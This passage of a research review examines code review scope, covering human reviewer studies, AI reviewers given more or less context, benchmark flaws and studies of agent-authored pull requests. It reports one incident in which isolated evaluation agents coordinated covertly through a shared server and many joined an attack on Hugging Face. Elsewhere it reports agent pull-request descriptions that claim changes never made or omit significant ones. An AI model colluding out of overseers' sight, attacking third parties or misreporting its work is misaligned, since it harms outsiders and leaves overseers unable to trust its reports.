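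The measure is broad. A later bug fix in a file doesn't prove that the earlier change caused the bug, and more than half of all files met the test. Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix. This may be because complicated files get more comments and have more bugs.

Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any particular file received a comment by about 8.7 percent. If that rate held throughout, ten more files would cut the odds to about 40 percent of their original value. The rate of later bug fixes was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small pull request may not give reviewers enough context. Another possibility is that developers make many tiny changes to files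 that already had problems.

In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) varied the order in which reviewers saw code, in an experiment where 92 developers completed 154 reviews of changes with planted problems. One group saw the changed tests first, and another first saw the changed *production code*, which does the program's actual work. Both groups could switch between the two with a button. A third group saw only the production code.

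Reviewers who saw the tests first found more bugs in the tests and the same proportion of bugs in the production code, but fewer of the production code's maintainability problems, such as misleading names and wrong documentation. Seeing the tests first shifted some of their attention but did not increase the total. An overseer who puts the riskiest files first might catch more of the faults that matter most but miss more in the other files.

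### Rules behind reviewers' comments

Some of the problems that reviewers find don't require their attention. Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, examined 1,323 review comments from 493 pull requests in about 400 projects. They rewrote each complaint as a violation of a general rule and asked what kind of static analyser could check that rule. For example, one reviewer had asked for a function to be moved to another file. The researchers turned this into a rule that a function belongs in a file of shared helpers if it uses only the data passed to it and other helper functions.

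Researchers estimated that analysers could in principle check the rules behind 76 percent of the code review comments they studied. In an earlier comparison, PMD, an existing analyser, could detect 16 percent of the problems found in code review. The higher figure is an upper limit, because some of the rules would need better analysers than exist now and many apply to only one project. It also depends on judgement, since when two researchers classified the same comments separately, their agreement on the type of analyser was only moderate.

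About a quarter of the comments concerned rules for a style checker, so many of those in the 76 percent have nothing to do with safety. The comments on problems that an ordinary analyser could not detect needed human judgement, for instance about whether a value's name still matched how the program used it.

A rule from one review can also be applied to other code, which is the most useful point for choosing between checking changes and auditing the whole. The club could run a rule like Anthropic's sample instruction about log lines on all its existing code, so a single comment on a diff could also lead it to old violations. However, Mehrpour and LaToza started from problems that reviewers had noticed, so their figures don't show how many missed problems such rules would catch.

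### Reviewed code and later faults

If review prevents faults, software with more of its changes reviewed should have fewer faults later. Researchers call the proportion of changes reviewed *review coverage*. Coverage also relates to scope, because code that entered without a review has never been in a reviewer's diff.

*A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) summarises mixed results from open-source projects. One study found that unreviewed code was twice as likely to introduce faults. Another found a significant link between review coverage and faults after release in only two of the four releases it examined.

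Shimagaki and colleagues repeated that second analysis on smartphone software at Sony Mobile, where about 1,000 people had made some 20,000 changes, 81 percent of which had been reviewed. They looked for features that predicted whether a software component would have at least one fault after release. Neither the share of changes reviewed nor the share of changed lines reviewed added anything useful to a model that already included size, earlier faults and similar factors.

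A third measure, the share of a component's changes made at Sony, did help predict faults after release. Components with a larger share were less likely to have one. Taken at face value, the model implies that the odds of a fault were about a quarter as high in a component made entirely at Sony as in an otherwise similar component made entirely outside. About 30 percent of the components came from outside, mainly from Google's Android and the chip maker Qualcomm. Senior staff could copy new versions of this code into Sony's repository without a review. They then submitted a merge for review, but reviewers concentrated on conflicts with Sony's own code and often overlooked outside code that merged cleanly.

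The usual measures covered only changes during the current project, while the share of changes made at Sony covered the code's whole history. Of the 20 senior developers who gave an opinion, 15 agreed that this difference probably explained why only the measure covering the longer period predicted faults. If they are right, the outside code was like an inherited state that the company had never audited, and good recent reviews were weak evidence of its quality.

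Another possible explanation is that outside code was harder to work with. In the same survey, 23 of 25 senior developers agreed that it took more time and effort to understand, extend or repair, so Sony's staff might have made more mistakes with it even if they had reviewed every line. The study can't show that auditing the outside code would have prevented the faults, although Sony's quality teams responded by starting to improve its tests.

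At Sony, components also had more faults after release when authors more often tested their own changes and approved that testing themselves. In interviews, four of five teams admitted that an author's view could bias the test. An author can confirm that a change does what they intended, but is less likely to test uses they didn't anticipate.

### Measured and inferred blind spots

In experiments that counted missed faults, reviewers found delocalised faults less often and found fewer faults in files near the end of a list. The Chromium study adds evidence from real reviews that they often miss security faults when a change touches many directories or when recognising the fault takes more than a few lines. These findings don't establish that showing reviewers more unchanged code would have helped. The students who traced references through the surrounding code did not clearly find more faults,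 though the idea is plausible and many professionals believe it.

The evidence is even weaker for harm divided among several changes. There is a little evidence on omission, from the few hard faults in the Dunsmore experiments. There is none on accumulation, interaction or activation, because no experiment followed reviewers through a long series of changes to one system. The claim that diff-scoped review misses such harm is an inference from how the harm arises and from cases such as Cloudflare's. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

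None of these studies examined an agent that produces changes at machine speed, and most of the data come from before agents could do such work. Automatic tools were already changing code at Google, but Sadowski and colleagues tried to filter out those changes to study human development. Studies of missed faults also need time, because someone has to discover the faults first. The Chromium reviews covered eight years.

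It is risky to apply the human results directly to agents, which can make many more changes than people do. The median Google developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. An agent that made 50 changes a week would need 12 or 13 reviewers working at that rate. If one person reviewed them all, the tiredness and haste that Paul and colleagues suspected in busy reviewers could become much worse.

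The experiments also contained far more faults than ordinary code. Each change that Spadini and colleagues used had four or five bugs. They planted most of these because, with fewer bugs, they would have needed many more participants to measure a difference. Someone who reads hundreds of mostly sound changes from an agent may come to expect the next one to be sound, and these experiments were too short to show how that affects the reviewer's attention.

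## Whether AI reviewers do better with more context

A researcher can give an AI reviewer the same change several times, each time with more of the unchanged code, and the model remembers nothing from its earlier attempts. Nobody has run this experiment on people, but several teams have run it on AI reviewers, with conflicting results. The teams added different kinds of context and scored the reviews in different ways.

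### A benchmark in which context lowered the scores

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an answer key) built from 350 pull requests in 65 open-source projects. The answer key is the comments that human reviewers wrote before the projects merged the requests. Kumar excluded requests with fewer than two substantial human comments, as well as those where AI tools had written more than 30 percent of the comments.

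Each request went into one of three groups, depending on where a reviewer would find evidence of a problem: in the changed lines, in other code in the same file, or in files that depend on the changed ones. Kumar then prepared three inputs for each request. Their size is measured in tokens, the units of text a language model processes, often short words or parts of longer ones.

| Input | What the model received | Tokens |
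|---|---|---|
| Diff | The diff, a short AI-written summary of it, and basic details such as the title | 2,000 |
| Surrounding code added | Also the functions around the changed lines and, for some languages, notes on how settings reach the code | 2,200 |
| Tests added | Also an outline of related tests | 2,500 |

Eight models reviewed 100 of the requests. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared their comments with the human ones and marked each AI comment as confirmed, plausible, or fabricated. A plausible comment was correct but raised an issue that no human had.

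On the diff and summary, the models found between 21 and 31 percent of the issues that people had raised. Each model also received an overall score between 0 and 1, and all eight scored lower on the richest input than on the diff. The largest drops were in the group that needs other code from the same file, where context ought to help most. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores show the pattern:

| Where the evidence is | Diff | Surrounding code added | Tests added |
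|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Other code in the same file | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Files that depend on the changed ones | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Kumar concludes that models can't reliably focus on the changed lines when the input mixes them with unchanged code, and advises teams to give AI reviewers only the diff.

### What the lower scores can support

This advice goes further than the evidence. At about ten tokens a line, 2,500 tokens is about 250 lines of code. Kumar compares the richest input to a reviewer who has the whole repository open, but no model received anything close to that. Even the diff was often incomplete, because Kumar capped it at four files and 1,200 tokens, while the median pull request changed six files. The surrounding code also came from the version before the change, so the input could include an old function next to the diff that altered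 it. The experiment tested whether a few hundred tokens of extra material helped, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer benefits from seeing the whole system.

The overall score combines several things:

score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision − 0.25 × share of fabricated comments + smaller rewards and penalties

*Recall* is the share of the known issues that a reviewer finds, and *precision* is the share of its comments that match a known issue. If a model's fabricated comments rose from 20 to 40 percent of the total and nothing else changed, its score would fall by 0.05. That is almost as much as Sonnet's score fell across all groups, from 0.190 to 0.135, when Kumar added the surrounding code. Kumar reports recall only for the diff, and mentions that models fabricated more on the richest input. The published figures don't show whether context made the models miss more issues or make more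 false claims.

The answer key also favours faults visible in the diff. Most human comments concern changed lines, and for about two-thirds of the 350 requests, the evidence is in the diff. If extra context helps a model find a real fault that no human mentioned, the comment counts as plausible but doesn't raise recall, and a review made up mostly of such comments can lose points.

Sonnet's results raise a doubt about the groups. Given only the diff, Sonnet scored higher where the evidence was supposedly elsewhere in the file (0.22) than where it was in the changed lines (0.18). The opposite would have been more likely if the missing code had been necessary.

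The paper is also inconsistent. Its text lists the three groups as 34, 40 and 26 percent of the dataset, but its table of statistics lists them as 66, 21 and 12 percent. It describes detection of cross-file issues as "near-zero", but its overall scores for that group, between 0.10 and 0.17 for three models, are similar to those for the other groups. It also states that every model's score falls at every step, but when the tests are added, Mistral Large 3 rises from 0.125 to 0.135 and Mistral Small from 0.080 to 0.091.

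All eight models scored lower when they received the surrounding code, so the drop is probably not due to chance. But newer models have replaced all eight, and a drop in this score is weak evidence that context harms review in general.

### Retrieved snippets in AACR-Bench

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on what human reviewers happened to mention. It combines 391 issues from human comments on 200 pull requests with 1,114 that AI models raised and experienced engineers confirmed. The engineers also judged how much context a reviewer would need to raise each issue, and decided that 754 needed only the diff, 518 needed the whole file, and 233 needed the wider repository.

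Five models reviewed the requests with no added context, then with three code snippets chosen by keyword search, and then with three chosen by comparing embeddings. The snippets made little difference. GPT-5.2 found 43 percent of the repository-level issues without snippets, 40 percent with keyword search and 42 percent with embeddings.

One possible reason a model could find 43 percent of these issues without the repository is that a reviewer can sometimes guess from a diff that something elsewhere will break, even if it needs the other file to be sure. The answer key may also be biased in these models' favor, because all five helped generate the candidate issues.

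The paper reports one large harm from context, a 31 percent drop in Claude Sonnet 4.5's *F1* with the keyword search. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The drop looks like a labelling mistake. The paper's separate recall figures for the three levels of context imply an overall recall of 43.6 percent for Claude with the keyword search, but the main table has 35.8 percent in Claude's row, which is the figure implied for another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. If the rows are matched to the right models, the keyword search changed no model's F1 by more than 0.7 points.

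Zhang and colleagues also ran each model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could search the repository on its own. Claude then wrote about one comment for every 11 patches, down from nearly two per patch. Its precision rose from 8.7 to 39.9 percent, but its recall on repository-level issues fell from 39 to 14 percent. That was now slightly higher than its recall on issues visible in the diff (12 percent). Claude Code changed the model's instructions and tools as well as its access to context, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of context.

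### Context selected to fit the change

The clearest gains come from a study that did not rely on review comments for its answer key. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 45 faults that had caused real losses at a short-video company. They traced each fault to the change that introduced it, then asked LLaMA 3.1 to review that change with four different inputs.

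Two of the inputs trace variables through the code. In `total = price * count`, the value of `total`, on the left, is calculated from `price` and `count`, on the right. The shorter trace shows where the variables on the left of changed lines come from. The longer trace also covers the variables on the right and includes the declarations of any functions that the changed lines call.

| Input | Share of the 45 faults found |
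|---|---|
| Diff | 23.7% |
| Function containing the change | 31.9% |
| Shorter trace | 37.0% |
| Longer trace | 39.3% |

These averages over three runs amount to about 11 faults with the diff and 18 with the longer trace. The extra code did not increase false alarms, which made up about 97 percent of comments with the diff and 94 percent with either trace.

The longer trace lost its advantage when Lu and colleagues kept only the three comments that the model rated most serious. Those comments caught 17.8 percent of the faults with the shorter trace and 13.3 percent with the longer one. Some faults turned up with only one of the four inputs, so a team might catch more by running several reviews with different context.

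The study is small, and the researchers were testing their own system. The company's code was in C++, and 31 of the 45 faults were code security errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Tracing a variable is a natural way to find such errors, so it might help less with other faults.

The relevance of the context matters as well as the amount. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a model list possible issues in 1,438 changes to Go code. They counted a list as successful if any comment on it led a second model to make exactly the same edit that the programmer had made after the human review.

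| Context added to the diff | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Random code from files in the same commit | 23.0% |
| Surrounding function and similar code from files in the same commit | 25.6% |
| The same, plus definitions and uses of names in the changed lines | 24.9% |

The test is strict, since the human reviewers' own comments led to the same edit only 36.1 percent of the time. Part of the gain may come from extra guesses, because the model listed an average of 3.1 issues without context and 4.1 with the best combination of context.

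Additional context can make a model stop reporting a real problem. In one case, a changed line passed the value "http" to a function in a part of the program that handled TLS, a different type of connection, and the human reviewer said the value should be "tls". The model noticed the problem when it saw similar code that used "http" with an HTTP function, but stopped reporting it when Sun and colleagues added the definitions and uses. The decline in the last row of the table may depend on the instructions, because with a simpler prompt, the combination of all three types of context did slightly better than any other.

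### Reviewers that search for themselves

Unlike the models in the experiments with fixed inputs, an agent can open files and look up unfamiliar functions as it reviews. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested such agents on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two private repositories at one large company. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before merging, and people had found the other half later. The agents could read any file and run the code, and nobody told them there was a bug.

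The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the open-source bugs within its five highest-ranked comments. Its reviews took about ten minutes and cost about $3 each on average. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same line, found 47.7 percent. Such a large improvement in about five months is a good reason not to rely on older measurements. These figures can't be compared directly with Kumar's, because an agent in this test had to find one known bug, while Kumar's models had to match every issue that people had raised.

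Even with searching, agents were more likely to find bugs that were visible in the diff, with 2.6 times the odds of detection after adjustment for factors such as the size of the change. For example, if agents found half of the other bugs, they would find about 72 percent of the visible ones. Only 23 percent of bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46 percent in the open-source set, and performance was as much as 25.5 percent lower in the private repositories. The difference in visibility alone explained a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code during training.

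Yang and colleagues did not run the same agents with only the diff, so their results don't show how many bugs the searching uncovered. They found that telling agents to be more comprehensive could raise detection by more than five points at little extra cost, although Opus 5 gained almost nothing.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, argue for restricting the search. Their tool, developed largely at the technology company Alibaba, returns at most 500 lines of a file or 100 search matches at a time. They compared it with Claude Code on AACR-Bench, using Claude Opus 4.6 in both:

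| | OpenCodeReview | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Comments written | 889 | 5,980 |
| Comments matching a known issue | 301 | 435 |
| Recall | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| F1 | 25.1% | 11.6% |

The restricted tool had the better F1 and used about one-fifteenth as many tokens. The freer search found 134 more issues but produced 5,000 more comments, so an overseer who most wants to avoid missing a fault might prefer it if someone can sort through them. The comparison comes from the restricted tool's makers, several of whom also worked on the benchmark. Their tool also filters out comments that the diff contradicts, so the limits on searching may not explain the whole difference.

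### Context supplied, found and used

An AI reviewer can fail because it wasn't given the relevant code, didn't find it on its own, or had it and drew the wrong conclusion. These failures need different fixes, but a low score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Yang and colleagues recorded what six leading models did in each review:

| Step | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Opened the file containing the bug | 95.6% |
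| Commented on that file | 80.2% |
| Identified the bug | 56.2% |

They conclude that the agents fail at diagnosing bugs rather than at finding the code. The figures support this only in part. The file containing a bug is often one that the change edits, so an agent can easily open it without finding the other code that explains the problem. At the sports club, an agent that read the file containing `find_member` would pass the first step even if it never looked at the login page. When the researchers examined failed reviews, they found that many required knowledge from elsewhere in the repository or from outside it.

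Context can also lead an agent to accept faulty code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. In another case, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the standard for judging the rest of the file. In the club's file, an agent that checked the new code against the comment "these functions return current members only" would find the fault, but an agent that assumed the comment was still accurate would miss it.

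Running the code is one way to test such statements. The agents ran code in only about 8 percent of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. In one review, Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools and built a small test that proved a required file was missing from the finished program.

An agent may also find and understand a fault but have instructions not to report it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes four review agents that can read the whole repository as it was before and after a change. Their prompts, much like OpenAI's rule for Codex, limit them to issues that the pull request "introduced or exposed". If such an agent noticed the club's double bookings but didn't report them, it would be following its instructions, so a benchmark shouldn't count the omission as a failure to use context.

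### Benchmarks that favour the diff

A benchmark can hide the value of context by leaving out issues that reviewers need context to find. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes CRBench, a set of about 300 AI-assisted changes at Meta. About 70 percent have at least one real issue that a reviewer found, and the rest are later versions of changes whose earlier issues their authors had resolved. The researchers removed review comments that were "not determinable from the diff alone".

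This is reasonable for testing how well a tool reads diffs. But it can make two very different reviewers look the same. Suppose people raised 100 issues, of which 60 are visible in the diff and 40 need other code:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found among the 60 visible in the diff | 30 | 30 |
| Issues found among the 40 that need other code | 0 | 20 |
| Recall on all 100 issues | 30% | 50% |
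| Recall after removing the 40 | 50% | 50% |

Precision could even make reviewer B look worse. Its 20 additional comments are correct, but they would count as false alarms because they no longer match anything in the answer key. A team that chose a reviewer by this score could pick the one that never looks beyond the diff.

Limited context can also affect the people who write the answer key. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) tested agents that sort material from software projects into categories, and examined 100 cases in which an AI method disagreed with the answer key. Some of the key's answers came from people who had seen only limited context. According to the study, scoring against such a key may underestimate methods that see more context.

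Using faults that people discovered later avoids some of these problems but introduces another. For bugs found after merging, Yang and colleagues looked at the lines that the repair deleted or modified, then used Git's history to find the pull request that had last changed them. This method can't trace a bug if the repair only adds lines. For example, if the club fixed its login fault by putting the membership check back on the login page, the fault would not enter a benchmark built this way. The method also assigns each bug to one main pull request, so it isn't designed to test whether a reviewer can recognise harm that two changes cause together.

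A reviewer would have to look at changes made over time to recognise such harm, for example by reading a cumulative diff. None of these experiments gave a model several weeks of changes to one system. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested five models on 150 samples, suggests that models would struggle with a long diff, since F1 was 15 times lower for large diffs than for small ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) comes closer to testing a series of changes, because its reviews span several rounds of discussion and revision. The best model's F1 was slightly above 0.55, and existing tools for reviewing pull requests missed many defects for which the evidence developed over several rounds.

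## What builds up in repositories where agents work

Public repositories record thousands of changes by agents, including some that nobody reviewed. Many studies of these changes use AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests that identifies the agent behind each one. The part researchers use most contains 33,596 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The agents opened them between December 2024 and July 2025, in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub). The findings therefore describe agents from that period. Because the studies reuse the same pull requests, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of independent samples.

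### Merges with no recorded review

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compares agents' pull requests in AIDev with people's pull requests from the same repositories and period. Of those that had been merged or closed, 9.6 percent of the agents' and 2.9 percent of the people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

Two minutes is little time to read a change, but someone may have read it before the pull request was opened. When a developer uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the pull request comes from the developer's own account, and the developer may check the work first and merge it as soon as the request is open. Repository owners and members started 43.8 percent of the agents' pull requests and wrote 27.8 percent of people's, so agents' work more often came from someone who could probably merge it.

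Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who had reviewed the AIDev pull requests. They also compared agents and people in repositories where both had contributed:

| Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents' (33,596) | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agents', in shared repositories (9,616) | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
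| People's, in shared repositories (5,574) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, a human reviewer took part about equally often whether the author was an agent or a person. Agents' work seems to get very little human attention across the whole dataset, but that probably has more to do with which repositories the agents worked in than with who wrote the code. Duma and colleagues also had to count silent approvals as no review, so somebody had read some of the "unreviewed" changes.

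The two studies are compatible, because Russo's figure depends on how quickly pull requests are merged as well as on whether they are reviewed. A person's pull request may also be merged without a review, but only after a day's wait.

### The repository as the unit of evidence

Russo argues that researchers and overseers should treat the repository as a unit of evidence, as well as the agent and the single pull request. In Russo's example, repository A deals with three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and repository B deals with three after 20, 40 and 80 hours. Within each repository, the longest wait is four times the shortest, but each wait in B is twenty times the corresponding wait in A, so most of the variation lies between the repositories. In the real data, differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in waits for agents' pull requests, measured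 on a logarithmic scale, after Russo had allowed for the size of the change, the agent, and features of the repository such as its popularity.

Pull requests from one repository therefore resemble each other, and a large number of them may reveal little about repositories in general. At Russo's estimated correlation of 0.39, 100 pull requests from a single repository give about as much information about the average wait as 2.5 from different repositories (100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.39)). Comparing agents is also hard, because 285 of the 392 repositories in this analysis had pull requests from only one of the five agents. If Codex's changes merge faster than Devin's, the difference may come from the repositories that use Codex rather than from Codex itself.

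Repositories differed more in how long they took to handle agents' pull requests than in how long they took to handle people's. Among 280 repositories with enough pull requests from both, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests. Written rules can't explain much of this, since only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on agents' contributions when an agent opened a pull request.

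Russo's other reason is that agents can affect one another through systems they share. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation, which were supposed to work in isolation, left messages for each other on a server that supplied software to all of them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An automatic scorer judged each agent on its own task. Signs of the message board had appeared weeks earlier, but nobody recognised their importance in time. A repository is also a shared system, but Russo measured waiting times and reviews in repositories, not attacks, and the repository did not matter more where several agents worked.

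### What human reviewers write

When people comment on an agent's change, they are often instructing an agent. In the shared repositories, Duma and colleagues classed 25.9 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests as commands to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6 percent on people's pull requests. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much anyone evaluated the code.

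Some review comments do mention code outside the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) searched 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing files, functions and other items that the change had not touched. The pull requests date from December 2024 to September 2026, so they include work by newer agents than those in AIDev. One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to a helper in an unchanged file.

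About 6.5 percent of the comments named such an item. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1 to 1.4 percent of comments had a match, so coincidence explains little of the result. But Farrag's program found only about 59 percent of the references in agents' pull requests, and about 82 percent of those it flagged were correct, which would put the true share at around 9 percent.

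Review comments pointing to existing code were more common in larger repositories, with odds about 1.4 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. The increase was almost the same on people's pull requests. Larger repositories have more existing code to point to, so the pattern doesn't show that agents know less than people about the surrounding code. It also doesn't show how often reviewers failed to point to existing code when they should have.

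Reviewers seem to take more care when a change is openly about security. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched titles and descriptions in AIDev for security terms and identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents, about 4 percent of the total. Maintainers took longer over these than over agents' other pull requests and merged a smaller share. The search would have missed a change like the club's five-line diff, whose description mentions only lapsed members and failed lookups.

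Reviewers say they don't reject AI-written changes on principle. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who wanted changes to have a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and an identifiable person to look after the code after it merges. These are stated preferences, and the two-minute merges suggest that projects don't always follow them.

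### Descriptions that misstate the change

A reviewer with little time relies on the description to decide where to look. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) checked the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. Their program scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. It marked 406 descriptions, or 1.7 percent, as clearly inconsistent with the change. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the program caught only 55 percent of such descriptions and was right about 74 percent of those it marked, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

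The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand:

| Problem with the description | Share |
|---|---|
| It claims changes that the agent did not make | 45.4% |
| It leaves out significant changes | 22.0% |
| It is generic or placeholder text | 18.8% |

A reviewer can catch a false claim in a pull request's description by looking for the promised change in the diff. A change that the description omits is more dangerous in a long diff, because the reviewer has no reason to look for it. Maintainers accepted 28.3 percent of the pull requests with clearly inconsistent descriptions and 80.0 percent of the rest. The 115 inconsistent ones they accepted made up about 0.6 percent of all merged pull requests.

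None of this is evidence that an agent meant to mislead. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests some of the false claims were plans the agent never carried out. An agent could also leave a change out of the description to hide it, but the study could not have distinguished that from carelessness.

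### Duplicated code

An accurate description may still leave out that the repository already has the code the agent is adding. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared agents' and people's pull requests in crewAI, the repository with the most pull requests in AIDev. They computed an embedding for every new function and for every function that existed before the change. The score of a pull request was the closest match between the two groups:

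score = the highest value of cos(v(f), v(g)) for any new function f and any existing function g

Here v(f) is the embedding of f, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers left out functions that a change had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.2867 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people.

A reviewer can't see this kind of duplication in a diff. Suppose the club's agent writes a function called `has_lapsed` for the staff page, while the code that sends renewal reminders already has one called `membership_over` that does the same thing in different steps. The new function is correct, and the diff doesn't show `membership_over` because that function hasn't changed. A text search for the new name wouldn't find it either. If the club later gives members an extra week to renew and updates only one of the functions, the staff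 page and the reminders will use different rules for who has lapsed.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's changes. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. But tone is a poor measure of vigilance, because a reviewer can notice a duplicate and object to it politely.

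The duplication result also needs confirmation from other projects, since it comes from 617 pull requests in a single repository. The average scores are low for a measure based on the closest match in the entire codebase, possibly because many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If so, part of the gap could arise because agents add new functions more often.

### Rework, reverts and security after the merge

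Duplicates and other weaknesses matter more if they lead to later repairs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied AIDev's 33,596 pull requests from agents and 4,027 from people in repositories where agents also worked. For the 26,283 that had merged and could be followed for 90 days, Kraishan counted later changes to the file each pull request had altered most. Kraishan also looked for messages indicating a *revert*, where someone undoes an earlier change.

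| Author | Share with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. The method misses a faulty change that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It may also count a revert of a different change to the same file.

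Kraishan found no more rework per changed line for any agent than for people. Claude Code had much less, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Authors who make large changes do better on this measure, because one later commit counts as 0.2 per 100 lines after a 500-line change and as 2 after a 50-line change. In raw numbers, Claude Code had only slightly fewer later commits than people.

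The security result also favours agents. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in three programming languages for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into the code. These appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's, an odds ratio of 0.63 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85). Codex wrote 59 percent of the agents' pull requests, so the pooled result depends heavily on one product. Claude Code's rate was 9.5 percent, though its changes were larger and so had more lines where a pattern could appear.

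Searching only the added lines is a diff-scoped check. It can find a password in a new line of code, but it would have missed the problem with the club's new log line, which became harmful only because of visitors' typing mistakes and an old setting. A suspicious pattern also isn't a confirmed weakness, and the study did not measure whether any of these patterns led to an attack or a loss. The figures therefore don't show whether agents cause severe harm more or less often than people.

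Newer data is less favourable to agents. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed changes in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, tracking each added line until a later change altered or removed it. Overall, agents' lines were altered or removed at about the same rate as people's, but the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 46 percent higher for agents' lines. Automated scans also showed that agents' changes introduced more security weaknesses and more outside libraries with known vulnerabilities.

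Xia and Miller also found signs that problems build up within projects. When agents had written a larger share of a project's code in one month, corrective work tended to increase the next month, including work by human developers. Across projects, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes merged without review was associated with about 6 percent more maintenance of agents' code. Projects that skip reviews may have other weaknesses, such as poor tests, so this doesn't prove that reviews would have prevented the repairs.

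The choice of method explains some of the disagreement. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines from AIDev repositories. Of these, 22 compared code across repositories. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 found that Devin's code was changed sooner than people's. When they allowed for similarities between lines in the same repository, only 3 did. Russo's statistical point applies here too, and it changes the conclusion about Devin.

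Code from agents that worked under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than code written by people. This may be a sign of quality, but code can also last because nobody looks at it again. When the team applied Xia and Miller's design to its own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how it identified them. Simple keyword rules matched human judgement much less closely than language models did. Under every method, people made most of the later changes to agents' code.

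### Agents that extend their own code

In real repositories, an agent's effect on the code is hard to separate from the effects of the project and the people who work on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having agents build programs from scratch and then extend their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent receives new requirements and the files it left behind, but no record of its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

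One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add other programming languages, more complex searches and automatic fixes. An agent that built assumptions about Python into the whole program has to work around them from then on.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in very complex functions:

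mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

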